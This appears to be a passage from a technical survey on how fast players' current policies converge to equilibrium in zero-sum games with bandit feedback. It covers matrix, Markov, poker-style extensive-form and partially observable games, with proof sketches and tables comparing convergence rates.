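Expected gaps can shrink faster because rare, large deviations add little to them. Suppose the max-player always goes left in a random 1% of games and plays its equilibrium policy in the rest. These deviations add only order 0.01 to the expected gap, yet after a million games they have given the min-player 10,000 very informative games, enough to detect a θ of about 0.01. In general, deviating in a share β of games adds about β to the expected gap and lets the min-player estimate θ to within about 1/√(βT). The two are equal at β =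 T^(-1/3). The same deviations contribute about √β to the root mean square gap, and setting √β = 1/√(βT) gives T^(-1/4).

This strategy cannot satisfy a guarantee that holds with high probability for all games of a run at once, because a long run almost certainly contains some of the bad games. To meet the guarantee, the max-player must keep z small in every game, so the calculation that gave a ≤ 1/4 applies. If the gap only had to be small with probability 95% in each game separately, two players with a common random seed could reach T^(-1/2) by exploring together in 4% of games and playing their average policies in the others.

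The theorem gives two limits, and later papers differ in which they quote. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* quotes the high-probability limit, t^(-1/4). Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(-1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, quote the limit in expectation, T^(-1/3). *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* lists both and calls them optimal. Both lower bounds and the algorithm that attains t^(-1/3) in expectation come from *The Harder Path*. The algorithm that attains t^(-1/4) with high probability comes from the 2026 log-barrier paper.

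The theorem also relies on a precise definition of "uncoupled", under which both policies may depend on shared random numbers and on the min-player's actions and payoffs, but not on the actions that the max-player drew. The max-player already knows its equilibrium policy in these games, so it doesn't need a record of its actions to learn. In principle, though, it could signal its past actions to the min-player through small changes in its later policies. *The Harder Path* acknowledges that nothing technically prevents such signalling, and its theorem doesn't cover it.

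### Playing the average policy

Playing the average policies would make the current policies good, but the players would then stop generating the data that low-regret algorithms need. *The Harder Path* therefore alternates at random between exploring and playing the average. In game t, with probability t^(-1/3), both players explore by playing one more game of a bandit algorithm with implicit exploration. Otherwise they play that algorithm's average policies. After T games, the bandit algorithm has played about T^(2/3) games, so the gap of its averages is of order T^(-1/3). The exploring games add a term of the same order to the expected gap. Other exploration probabilities give the best rate for every p up to 2.

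Both players have to explore in the same games. If only one did, it would learn to play against the other's average policy and the regret argument would fail. A timetable fixed in advance would coordinate them, but the gap would then certainly be large in the scheduled games. The algorithm instead shifts the timetable by a random number that the players share before the first game. The paper calls the method impractical, since the players still compute averages and learn nothing from the games in which they play those averages.

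Cai and colleagues avoided the shared number in their 2025 paper by having each player always play a running average. Each player runs a hidden learner and, in phase k, plays the average of that learner's first k policies. With full feedback, the player sees the loss vector against the opponent's average policy. Because losses are linear in the opponent's policy, k times this vector minus k − 1 times the previous phase's vector is exactly the loss vector against the opponent's newest hidden policy. The hidden learners therefore receive the same feedback as if they were playing each other.

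A bandit learner has to estimate the loss vector by playing the same average many times, and multiplying the estimate by k also multiplies its error by k. Phase k therefore lasts on the order of k⁴ games, and a fraction 1/k of the play is uniform exploration. Each action is played on the order of k³ times, so the estimate is off by about k^(-3/2) and the magnified error is about k^(-1/2). Over the first k phases, the squares of the magnified errors add up to about ln k, which the hidden learner can tolerate. After k phases, the gap is about 1/k and the players have played about k⁵ games. The gap after t games is therefore about t^(-1/5), with high probability, at every t and without communication between the players.

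Maiti and colleagues shortened the phases to k³ games and so reached T^(-1/4), but under different feedback. Their players choose points from convex sets, such as prices or quantities, and observe the exact payoff of the chosen points. In a matrix game this would mean seeing the expected payoff of the two mixed policies instead of the payoff of two sampled actions. The player compares pairs of games. In one it plays the average policy, and in the other it moves a tiny fraction λ of the way towards a test point. It subtracts 1 − λ times the first payoff from the second and divides by λ. The only noise comes from the opponent's moves, which are also of size λ, so the noise stays bounded after the division. The player therefore no longer has to play much worse in order to explore.

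Maiti and colleagues stress that the two kinds of feedback aren't comparable, even when the convex sets are ordinary sets of mixed policies. The proof of the lower bound depends on random payoffs, so it doesn't show that T^(-1/4) is the best possible rate here. Their result holds with high probability, whereas the earlier rate for this problem, T^(-1/6) from 2024, applied only to the players' expected policies, which can form an equilibrium even when the policies in any single run do not.

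### Regularising the game

The first finite rate for current policies under bandit feedback relied on regularisation. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) added the term τ_t ln μ(a) to each action's loss in the exponential update with implicit exploration. In game t the step size is t^(-5/8), the constant in the divisor is t^(-3/8) and τ_t is t^(-1/8). The game with this extra term has a unique equilibrium, whose gap in the original game is of order τ_t. This equilibrium moves as τ_t shrinks, and they proved that the current policies follow it closely enough to have a gap of order t^(-1/8) with high probability. They also proved a rate of t^(-1/6) in expectation.

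*The Harder Path* improved the analysis for a fixed τ and a fixed number of games T. Its second algorithm uses plain importance sampling, which avoids the bias of implicit exploration. After t games, the expected relative entropy between the regularised equilibrium and the policies is at most 2(A + B)/(τ²t), so the distance between them is of order 1/(τ√t). The regularisation adds a gap of order τ. With τ = T^(-1/4), both terms are of order T^(-1/4) at the end of the run, and so is the root mean square gap.

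Earlier in the run, the bound is only T^(1/4)/t^(1/2). In a run of 10^8 games, it gives no guarantee until game 10,000 and guarantees about 0.1 at game one million, where t^(-1/4) would be 0.03. The paper extends the guarantee to every game by starting new runs with smaller τ and gradually switching to them, but the players again need a common random seed to switch together. The proof fails for the more natural approach of decreasing τ continuously, because the regularised equilibrium can move too slowly towards the true one when an equilibrium policy gives some action probability zero.

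### The log-barrier method

The 2026 log-barrier paper removed the need for a fixed end date and a shared seed. It replaces entropy with the log-barrier Ψ(μ) = −Σ_a ln μ(a), which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. In game t, each player does the following:

1. Play an action drawn from μ^t and observe the loss.
2. Estimate the loss vector by plain importance sampling, and subtract τ_t/μ^t(a) from the estimate for each action a. Call the result ℓ̂^t.
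3. Set μ^{t+1} = argmin over μ of η_t⟨ℓ̂^t, μ⟩ + D(μ‖μ^t), where D is the distance derived from Ψ.

The step size η_t is proportional to t^(-3/4) and the regularisation τ_t to t^(-1/4) times a logarithm. (The algorithm counts games from a starting value T_0 instead of zero to keep the first updates stable.)

Solving step 3 shows why the log-barrier suits bandit feedback. The new probabilities satisfy

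1/μ^{t+1}(a) = 1/μ^t(a) + η_t ℓ̂^t(a) + λ,

where the number λ makes them sum to 1. Suppose a player takes an action that has probability 0.001 and loses 1, so the importance-sampled estimate is 1,000. With a step size of 0.01 and no regularisation, the exponential update divides the action's probability by e^10, or about 22,000, before rescaling. The log-barrier update raises 1/μ from 1,000 to 1,010, so it divides the probability by only 1.01. However rare the action is, one bad result changes its probability by a factor of at most 1 + η_t, apart from λ and the regularisation. This limit holds in every game, whereas entropy limits the size of an update only on average, and it is what makes a high-probability bound possible without implicit exploration.

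### A short version of the proof

*Optimal last-iterate convergence* explains its argument with a simplified algorithm that uses ordinary Euclidean distance, ignores the constraints on probabilities and assumes that the noise in the estimates has bounded variance. Let w be both players' policies written as one vector, and let F(w) list the expected loss of every action of both players. Without constraints, an equilibrium is a point where F(w) = 0. The regularised version is F_τ(w) = F(w) + τw, and the update is

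w^{t+1} = w^t − η_t · (an unbiased estimate of F_{τ_t}(w^t)).

This proof tracks U_t = ‖F_{τ_t}(w^t)‖², which measures how far the current policies are from satisfying the equilibrium condition. Earlier proofs tracked the distance between w^t and the regularised equilibrium, but that equilibrium moves whenever τ_t changes.

In a zero-sum game ⟨F(w) − F(w′), w − w′⟩ is never negative, because what one player gains the other loses. Adding τw makes this product at least τ‖w − w′‖². On average the update moves w by −η_t F_{τ_t}(w^t), so the regularisation lowers U_t by at least 2τ_tη_t U_t. The size of the random step adds at most a constant times η_t². Together,

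E[‖F_{τ_t}(w^{t+1})‖²] ≤ (1 − 2τ_tη_t)U_t + O(η_t²).

With τ_t = τt^(-1/4) and η_t = t^(-3/4)/τ, the product τ_tη_t is 1/t and η_t² is of order t^(-3/2). Lowering τ_t to τ_{t+1} changes the squared norm by a further amount of order t^(-5/4)·√U_t, which half of the reduction can absorb, apart from another term of order t^(-3/2). The result is

E[U_{t+1}] ≤ (1 − 1/t)U_t + O(t^(-3/2)).

A sequence of this kind shrinks as t^(-1/2). Taking the square root gives ‖F_{τ_t}(w^t)‖ of order t^(-1/4), and removing the regularisation term τ_t w^t adds an error of the same order.

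The exponents come from balancing noise and bias. Let τ_t = t^(-a) and η_t = t^(-b). The noise settles at about √(η_t/τ_t) = t^(-(b−a)/2), and the bias is t^(-a). The error shrinks fast enough to match these rates only if a + b ≤ 1. Setting b = 1 − a and equating the noise and the bias gives a = 1/4 and b = 3/4.

For real policies, importance-sampled estimates don't have bounded variance in Euclidean distance, so the full proof measures them in a norm that changes with the current policy. In this norm their size is at most 2 in every game. The probability constraints require a similar change to U_t, and a variant of the Azuma–Hoeffding argument replaces the expectation by a bound that holds for the whole run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every game t is at most

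2(A + B) · τ · ln((t + T_0)/δ) · (t + T_0)^(-1/4).

The paper doesn't work out how large τ and T_0 must be, and it says the constants would be high in theory. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* extracts a dependence of d²·t^(-1/4) from the proof for games with d actions per player. The log-barrier method would then need d⁸/ε⁴ games to reach a gap of ε, whereas playing the running average needs d/ε⁵. The log-barrier method settles the dependence on t, but its proven bound is better than the older one only for gaps below 1/d⁷, which is already less than 0.01 with two actions per player.

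### Seeing the opponent's actions

The lower bound no longer holds if each player sees what the other did. In the game with the unknown θ, the max-player can then stay at its equilibrium policy. The min-player groups its results by whether the max-player went left or right, and compares the losing frequencies of 2/3 − θ and 1/3 + θ. Detecting a θ of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 games, instead of the 100 million needed when actions are hidden and the max-player deviates by only 0.01.

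Observation alone doesn't solve the problem for larger games. A simple approach is to estimate the payoff matrix, solve it and mix in some uniform exploration. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* proves only a t^(-1/4) bound for this method, because some entries are sampled only when both players explore at once, and exploring more often makes the current policies worse. Dropping actions once they look bad also causes problems, as the following game shows (entries are the row player's losses).

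| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −θ |
| Row 3 | 0 | θ | 0 |

For a small positive θ, the pair (row 3, column 3) has a gap of only 2θ. To learn this, the players have to play row 2 against column 3 or row 3 against column 2, and each of those pairs has a gap of 1 + θ. In an ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, trying an action reveals how good that same action is.

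The paper's own algorithm works in epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch, both players average the observed payoffs for every pair of actions in the previous epoch, solve the estimated game with a log-barrier of strength τ for each player, and play the solution until the epoch ends. Let x_i and y_j be the resulting probabilities of row i and column j. The optimality conditions imply that the estimated gap, measured against deviations to row i and column j, is at most

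2dτ − τ/x_i − τ/y_j.

The estimate for an action with small probability x_i has an error of about β/√x_i, for some β of order t^(-1/2). The term −τ/x_i offsets this error, since β/√x_i − τ/x_i is never more than β²/(4τ). With τ also of order t^(-1/2), every part of the bound is of that order. The data come from the previous epoch's policies, but they still cover the new ones because each action's probability provably grows by a factor of at most 16d from one epoch to the next. The resulting gap is of order d²·t^(-1/2), with high probability at every t.

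Four months later, in September 2026, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* reduced the factor d² to √d, which is the best possible up to logarithms. It returns to hidden learners whose average the players play. Each player sees both actions and can compute both policies, so it can estimate the loss against the opponent's hidden policy by reweighting a single payoff, which replaces the long estimation phases. The weights become large where the hidden and played policies differ, so in those rounds the algorithm gives the hidden policies less influence on the average. Each phase starts from the previous phase's result, keeps the gap at most 5/4 times the accuracy already reached, and then at least halves it. Each update takes time proportional to d, and the algorithm doesn't need to store a matrix.

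The table compares the matrix-game bounds that hold at every t. The last column is for ten actions per player and a gap of 0.01, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Year | Rate | Sense | What the players share | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy regularisation | 2023 | t^(-1/8) | high probability | nothing | 10^20 |
| Entropy regularisation | 2023 | t^(-1/6) | expectation | nothing | 10^15 |
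| Running average | 2025 | t^(-1/5) | high probability | nothing | 10^11 |
| Random exploration, otherwise the average | 2025 | t^(-1/3) | expectation | a random seed | 9 × 10^7 |
| Entropy regularisation with new runs | 2025 | t^(-1/4) | root mean square | a random seed | 2 × 10^9 |
| Log-barrier | 2026 | t^(-1/4) | high probability | nothing | 10^16 |
| Estimated matrix with log-barrier | 2026 | t^(-1/2) | high probability | their actions | 10^8 |
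| Reweighted hidden learners | 2026 | t^(-1/2) | high probability | their actions | 10^5 |

A self-play program can usually record both players' actions and so avoid the T^(-1/4) limit. This limit applies when the players are separate or the program keeps them uncoupled.

### Fully observed games with several states

In a Markov game, the players' actions also determine the next state. If both players see the state, each state resembles a matrix game whose payoffs include the value of the next state. Cai and colleagues extended their 2023 method to such games, with a rate just slower than t^(-1/9) with high probability. Zhang's *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (October 2026) improved this to t^(-1/4). The players see the states and their own payoffs but not each other's actions, and they share no random seed. A matrix game is a Markov game with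 one state, so the lower bound for matrix games also applies here and the exponent can't be improved.

The game never ends, and a reward k steps in the future counts ρ^k times as much as one now, for some ρ < 1. With high probability, the gap in every round t is at most of order

(A + B) · (L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − ρ)^(9/4) · (t + 1)^(1/4)),

up to logarithmic factors. L is an upper bound on the expected time to get from any state to any other, and it must hold whatever policies the players use. The algorithm doesn't need to know L, but the theorem requires L to be finite. It therefore excludes games in which a player can avoid some state forever. For games without this condition, Cai and colleagues proved a rate of t^(-1/10) for a weaker measure. It averages the gap over the states visited and assumes equilibrium play from the next step on.

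Markov games are difficult because the policies learn from payoffs that include estimated future values, and those values depend on the policies. If the algorithm changed the values after every step, the matrix game at a rarely visited state could change many times before the players returned to it. Zhang therefore holds the values fixed until every state has come up at least once. In the meantime, the policies follow log-barrier updates, and a separate moving average tracks what the new values should be. The algorithm then moves the values a small, limited distance towards that average and lowers the regularisation τ. It lowers τ more slowly while the values are still far from the average.

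Once τ is small, each pass through all the states moves the values by at most an amount of order τ⁵. When the values are close to their targets, τ falls by an amount of the same order in each pass, so bringing the regularisation down to τ takes on the order of 1/τ⁴ passes. Each pass takes on the order of L + 1 rounds on average, which gives the rate t^(-1/4). The number of rounds needed to reach a given gap also grows as 1/(1 − ρ)^9, a factor of a billion for ρ = 0.9.

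## How fast can the current policies converge when information is hidden?

In games with hidden information, a 2026 algorithm brings the current policies toward equilibrium at a rate of t^(-1/4) with high probability, and no uncoupled algorithm can guarantee a faster rate for all such games. However, the algorithm updates a player's whole tree after every game, and its guarantee has large constants. Policy-gradient methods also provably converge, but their guarantees are weaker or less specific.

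### The limit carries over from matrix games

A matrix game is a POMG with one step and one information set per player. *The Harder Path* uses hard games with random payoffs, whereas the state and both actions determine the reward in a POMG. A POMG can still represent these games if chance draws one of 16 hidden states, one for each combination of wins and losses in the four cells of the payoff table. An algorithm for all POMGs must therefore handle these games, so the matrix-game limits of t^(-1/3) in expectation and t^(-1/4) with high probability also apply to it.

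The theorem covers games in which the players never see each other's actions, so it doesn't establish how fast policies can converge in games like Kuhn poker, where the bets are public and only the cards are hidden. The t^(-1/2) rate in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* doesn't establish this either, because it relies on knowing which entry of the payoff matrix produced each reward. In poker the same bets can follow different deals, so seeing the bets isn't enough to identify the entry.

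One could also turn a game tree into a matrix game by treating every complete plan as a single action. The matrix-game algorithms would then apply with their rates unchanged, because each player could draw a plan, play it and see the reward. But the second player in 52-card Kuhn poker has 104 information sets and therefore 2^104 plans (about 2 × 10^31), while the sequence form of that player's strategy has only 208 entries. A practical algorithm has to achieve the same exponents while working with the sequence form.

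### The first finite rate

*Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021) proves that, with full feedback, the current policies of several optimistic algorithms converge. These algorithms use the latest loss vector as a forecast of the next one, and some converge exponentially fast. A bandit learner never sees a whole loss vector, only the information sets, actions and rewards of the games it plays. *Learning Imperfect Information Extensive-form Games with Last-iterate Convergence under Bandit Feedback* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the first finite rate for this case, proving that the current policies converge to equilibrium at a rate of t^(-1/8).

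The algorithm uses entropy regularisation to stop the policies from cycling. It weights the entropy by a "virtual transition", a made-up probability of moving from an information set and action to each information set that can follow. The real probabilities depend on chance and on the opponent, so the player doesn't know them. Let q(x) be the product of the virtual probabilities on the way to x. It plays the same role as p* in Balanced FTRL, so the numbers q(x) · μ_{1:h}(x, a) at one step form a probability distribution. Its negative entropy is

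Σ q(x) μ_{1:h}(x, a) · ln( q(x) μ_{1:h}(x, a) ).

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so this expression splits into a separate term for each information set, and a program can work through the tree one decision at a time. Bai and colleagues had interpreted their balanced exploring policies in a similar way. Such weights normally require the player to know its own tree in advance.

Regularisation makes efficient updates harder because it pulls the policy towards uniform play at every information set after every game, whereas IXOMD changes the policy only along the path just played. Zhao and colleagues designed their virtual transition so that the player can replace the exact update with an efficient approximation.

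Cai and colleagues had proved the same exponent for matrix games in 2023, also with entropy regularisation. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) extended the approach to a wider class of games. Its policies approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(-1/4) in relative entropy, but *The Harder Path* points out that this guarantees only t^(-1/8) for the gap, because the difference between two policies can be as large as the square root of their relative entropy.

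### The log-barrier on a game tree

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* extends its algorithm to game trees by applying the log-barrier to the sequence form:

Ψ(μ) = −Σ ln μ_{1:h}(x, a),

where the sum runs over all of the player's information sets and actions. The rest of the update is the same as in a matrix game, with these products in place of the action probabilities.

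This barrier doesn't pull the player towards uniform play. Consider the first player in Kuhn poker with a king, who passes with probability p and then calls a bet with probability c. The four products are 1 − p, p, pc and p(1 − c), so the barrier for this card is

−ln(1 − p) − 3 ln p − ln c − ln(1 − c).

The barrier is smallest at p = 3/4 and c = 1/2. Passing gets three times the weight of the alternative because its probability appears in three of the four products. In general, the barrier pulls the player towards choosing each action in proportion to the number of entries in that action's branch, which resembles balanced exploration.

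The matrix-game proof carries over with few changes because the expected reward is linear in each player's sequence form. The proof needs the loss estimates to stay bounded in a norm that multiplies each entry by its probability under the current policy. On a tree, an estimate has one nonzero entry per step for each player, equal to the observed loss divided by that probability. The norm cancels the division, leaving the observed loss, which is at most 1. The estimate's norm is therefore at most 2H, compared with 2 in a matrix game, however unlikely the path was.

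The number of entries in the two trees, K = XA + YB, enters when the proof converts regularisation into a gap. At an equilibrium of the regularised game, each entry's loss, after an adjustment for the constraints on the policy, equals τ divided by the entry's product. Its contribution to the expected loss is the loss times the product, or τ. Adding up all entries bounds the gap by τK. The current policies only approximate the regularised equilibrium, which doubles the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in every game t is at most

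2(XA + YB) · τ · ln((t + T_0)/δ) · (t + T_0)^(-1/4).

As in matrix games, the paper doesn't compute the required values of τ and T_0, which depend on K and δ.

For Kuhn poker, K is 24. Without τ, T_0 and the logarithm, the bound falls to 0.01 after (48/0.01)^4, or about 5 × 10^14, games. The theorem's conditions make the omitted factors larger than 1, so the full figure is higher. By comparison, the full bound for the average policies of IXOMD falls to 0.01 after 135 million games. The bound for the current policies may also grow faster with the size of the game than the factor K alone would make it, since τ presumably has to grow with the size of the tree, as it does with the number of actions in matrix games.

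Computation is the other cost. Solving the mirror-descent step gives

1/μ^{t+1}_{1:h}(x, a) = 1/μ^t_{1:h}(x, a) + η_t ℓ̂^t_h(x, a) + λ_x − Σ λ_{x′},

where ℓ̂^t includes the regularisation term and the last sum runs over the information sets x′ that can directly follow x and a. In a matrix game, a player has to find a single number λ that makes its probabilities sum to 1. Here it has to find one number for each information set, and the equations link each number to those above and below it in the tree. The regularisation term is also nonzero for every entry, so the policy changes even at information sets that the game missed. An update therefore takes time of order at least K for both players together, while IXOMD updates take time of order HA. The player also has to know its whole tree before it starts. The paper leaves open whether a program could postpone the changes at an information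 set until a game reaches it.

The table ignores constants and the size of the game.

| Method | Year | Policies that converge | Rate | Games to halve the gap | Games for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual transition | 2025 | current | t^(-1/8) | 256 times as many | 10^16 |
| Log-barrier on the sequence form | 2026 | current | t^(-1/4) | 16 times as many | 10^8 |
| IXOMD | 2021 | average | T^(-1/2) | 4 times as many | 10^4 |

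The log-barrier method thus has a much better convergence rate than the method of Zhao and colleagues, but each update takes more computation. As published, it has to traverse the game after every hand, so it can't be used in games too large for that.

### Results for general convex sets

The algorithm of Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) does not apply to poker under bandit feedback because it requires the exact expected reward of the two chosen policies. In Kuhn poker, this is the average over all six deals and both players' random choices, but one hand shows the result of only one deal. If the exact expected reward were available, the algorithm's t^(-1/4) rate might extend to game trees, because sequence-form policies form a convex set and the expected reward is linear in them.

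The players could approximate the exact reward by averaging over many games, but learning would then take many more games. The pairs of policies that the algorithm compares in phase k differ only by a fraction 1/k², so noise in single rewards would hide the difference unless the players averaged each reward over about k⁴ games. Phase k would then take about k⁷ games instead of k³, and the gap after t games would be about t^(-1/8). Increasing the fraction to 1/k would improve this rough estimate only to t^(-1/6).

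*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* also assumes exact rewards for its main results, but an additional theorem allows zero-mean noise. The reward from a single game equals V(μ, ν) plus such noise, so this theorem is a closer match for game trees, although the method would use only the total reward and ignore the path of play.

### Policy gradient with one game per update

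Policy-gradient methods adjust a player's action probabilities to raise its expected reward, using gradients estimated from ordinary games. They are standard in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that such a method converges in games with hidden information. Its algorithm, QFR, learns from one sampled game at a time.

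QFR divides the observed loss by the probability of the player's last action alone, while plain importance sampling divides it by the probability of all the player's actions on the path. If a player passes with probability 1/100 and then folds with probability 1/100, QFR divides the loss from folding by 1/100, and plain importance sampling divides it by 1/10,000. On average, QFR's estimate equals the counterfactual value multiplied by the player's own probability of reaching the information set, a product that Liu and colleagues call the trajectory Q-value. The estimates are much less noisy than those from plain importance sampling, but learning is slow at information sets that the player seldom reaches.

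The regulariser has to fit this kind of estimate. The dilated entropy in IXOMD weights each information set by the player's own probability of playing towards it. QFR instead weights it by the probability that the game actually gets there, which includes chance and the opponent. A program can then estimate this "bidilated" regulariser by adding up the local terms along the sampled game. After each game, QFR works backwards along the path:

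1. At each visited information set, start from the final reward, subtract τ times the player's own regularisation terms from later in the game, and add τ times the opponent's.
2. Divide the result by the probability of the action taken.
3. Take an optimistic mirror-descent step at that information set, keeping every action's probability above a fixed minimum.

The opponent's terms depend on its policy at the information sets it visited. A self-play program can look up that policy, but a player who sees only its own information sets, actions and rewards cannot, so QFR needs more than strict bandit feedback.

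With step sizes of order T^(-1/2), Liu and colleagues prove that the distances between the policies and the equilibrium of the regularised game sum to order √T with high probability. At least one policy in the run is therefore within order T^(-1/2) of that equilibrium, which they call best-iterate convergence. The theorem doesn't identify that policy, and finding it by computing exploitability requires access to the full game. The average distance is also of order T^(-1/2), so a policy drawn at random from the run would work too.

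This T^(-1/2) rate bounds a Bregman divergence, so it is not comparable with the rates for the exploitability gap. The divergence behaves like a squared distance, which means the policies themselves are within order T^(-1/4) of the regularised equilibrium. This exponent comes from taking a square root and is unrelated to the effect of exploration in the 2021 work or the limit for current policies. The regularised equilibrium has a gap of order τ in the original game, and playing more games doesn't reduce that gap unless τ also shrinks.

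The constants can be very large. The proof requires decisions early in the game to change much more slowly than later ones, so that the later ones can adapt. Each step size must be at most cτ times the step sizes further down the tree, where c is a constant that depends on the game. If cτ is 0.01, the first of five successive decisions has a step size at least 10^8 times smaller than the last.

### Policy gradient with a polynomial bound

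Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, prove that the last policies of a regularised policy-gradient method form an ε-approximate equilibrium after a number of games that is polynomial in 1/ε and, with one qualification, in the size of the game.

The main obstacle is that the expected reward isn't concave in the action probabilities, so a policy can be poor even though no small change improves it. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker always bets after a pass and calls half of all opening bets. A first player with a king earns 3/2 by betting and 2 by passing and then calling. If it always bets but would fold after passing, it earns 3/2 and can't improve through small changes. Passing slightly more often lowers its reward, because it would then fold, and raising its probability of calling has no effect,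 because it never faces a bet.

Exploration removes such traps. At the start of each game, with probability γ, each player picks one of its own X information sets at random, plays the actions that lead there, and then returns to its policy. With γ = 0.1, the first player in Kuhn poker passes in at least one in 60 of the hands where it holds a king. Calling a bet after that pass now raises its reward, and once it calls more than five times in six, passing with a king becomes better than betting.

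The proof uses the sequence form to make this precise. With regularisation, the function a player minimises is strongly convex in its sequence form, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount m. Action probabilities are ratios of sequence-form products, and exploration keeps the denominators at γ/X or more. A small change in the sequence form therefore changes the action probabilities by at most a bounded factor L. Ignoring the constraints on probabilities, the chain rule then gives

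f(x) − f* ≤ (L²/2m) · ‖∇f(x)‖²,

where f(x) is the player's regularised loss at action probabilities x and f* is the smallest possible loss. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It guarantees that a policy with a small gradient is close to a best response.

The two players take turns updating their policies, and one learns much faster than the other. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect improves its policy against an opponent who exploits it. For each update, the program plays a batch of games with both policies fixed and estimates the gradient from the rewards and the player's own actions. Each player's estimate includes only its own regularisation term, so unlike QFR this method doesn't need the opponent's policy. But the players have to agree on when each one updates and who learns faster.

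Kalogiannis and Farina give versions of their method for policies stored as tables of probabilities and for softmax policies, the form that neural networks usually produce. The softmax versions converge in expectation. The main theorems give polynomial bounds on the number of updates and the batch size but not the exponents, so one can't compare the method's rate with t^(-1/4). The guarantee also applies to the end of a run whose accuracy the players choose beforehand, so it isn't restricted by the t^(-1/4) limit, which concerns guarantees for every game in a run.

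The qualification is a factor of 2^D in the bounds, where D is the depth of the game tree. Kalogiannis and Farina regard this factor as polynomial because the depth of a tree is logarithmic in its size. That holds for balanced trees, but in the game with 20 chances to stop or continue, the factor is at least about a million even though the game has only 20 information sets.

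## What can be proved when the game is not a small tree?

When a game has tree structure and perfect recall, path probabilities factor, so the expected reward is linear in a player's sequence form and importance sampling is possible. Any finite POMG meets both assumptions once its states and information sets include the whole history, but the resulting tree can be so large that a bound linear in X is useless.

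### How fast the tree grows

One example is a one-player game with two hidden states. At each step the player gets one of two noisy signals of the state and chooses one of two actions, and the state may then change. Three numbers describe a step: how often the signal is right, and how likely the state is to stay the same after each action. But perfect recall requires a separate information set for every sequence of signals and actions so far. There are two information sets at the first step, and each later step has four times as many as the one before, so X = 2(4^H − 1)/3. The last column of the table gives XA/ε² for ε = 0.01, which is the order of the best bounds for trees, ignoring logarithms and powers of H.

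| Steps | Numbers that describe the game | Information sets | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 15 | 682 | 1.4 × 10^7 |
| 10 | about 30 | 699,050 | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| 20 | about 60 | 7.3 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^16 |

A simulator that plays a million games a second would take about 460 years for the last row. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022) use a game of this kind to prove that any equivalent tree with perfect recall has at least about 4^(H−1) information sets, so the growth is unavoidable. For a 20-step game in which two players each have two signals and two actions, their general construction gives a tree with up to 16^20 (about 10^24) states.

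Despite these figures, the game itself may not be hard to learn. The hardest trees with X information sets require on the order of XA/ε² games, but this game has only about 60 unknown numbers. Tree algorithms can't take advantage of this because they keep a separate policy for every history, even when two histories leave the player with the same beliefs about the hidden state.

### Why hidden states can be hard to learn

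Some games with few hidden states need exponentially many samples. Suppose a lock has a code of 20 binary digits. The player enters one digit per step, sees nothing until the end, and earns 1 only if every digit was right. At each step the hidden state has two values, "no mistake so far" and "a mistake". There are 2^20 codes, and a failed attempt rules out only one, so the player needs about 524,000 attempts on average. If the player could see the hidden state, it would know at once when it first entered a wrong digit and would need at most 21 attempts.

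The lower bound of Bai and colleagues uses almost the same game. The number of samples required is only linear in X, because every sequence of digits leads to its own information set, but it is exponential in terms of hidden states, actions and steps. Liu and colleagues trace the general result for one player to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who proved in 2016 that the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy can be exponential in the length of the game.

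Computation is a separate obstacle. Even with a single player who knows all the probabilities, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete in general. It is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists expect it to take more than polynomial time.

### Weakly revealing games

The lock is hard because its signals carry no information about the hidden state. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition on the emission matrix, which has one column per hidden state giving the probability of each joint signal, that is, each combination of what the two players see. A game is α-weakly revealing if the smallest of the matrix's S singular values is at least α > 0 at every step. It follows that if b and b′ are two probability distributions over hidden states and E is the emission matrix, then

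‖E(b − b′)‖ ≥ α‖b − b′‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Different beliefs about the state therefore always predict measurably different signals.

Suppose the lock has a light that shows whether there has been a mistake, and the light is right with probability q. Then α = |2q − 1|. If the light is right half the time, α = 0 and the player is no better off than without it. If it is right 60% of the time, α = 0.2 and the player can work out the code digit by digit, where checking one digit takes on the order of 1/0.2² = 25 attempts.

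The condition applies to both players' signals together, so neither player has to identify the state alone. In Kuhn poker, neither player's card reveals the other's, but the two cards and the betting together determine the state, so α = 1. Liu and colleagues show that one can rewrite every tree game with perfect recall as a game with α = 1. The rewritten game can have as many as XY hidden states, which is 10,816 for Kuhn poker with 52 cards, whereas XA + YB is 416. The method is therefore mainly of interest for games with few hidden states and many histories.

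If there are more hidden states than joint signals, a single signal can't distinguish all the states, but several in a row may. The extended condition covers m consecutive steps. With four joint signals, four joint actions and 1,000 hidden states, m must be at least 3. The number of games needed then includes a factor that grows exponentially with m. For m = 3, this factor is 4³ = 64 or a power of it.

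### Optimistic maximum likelihood

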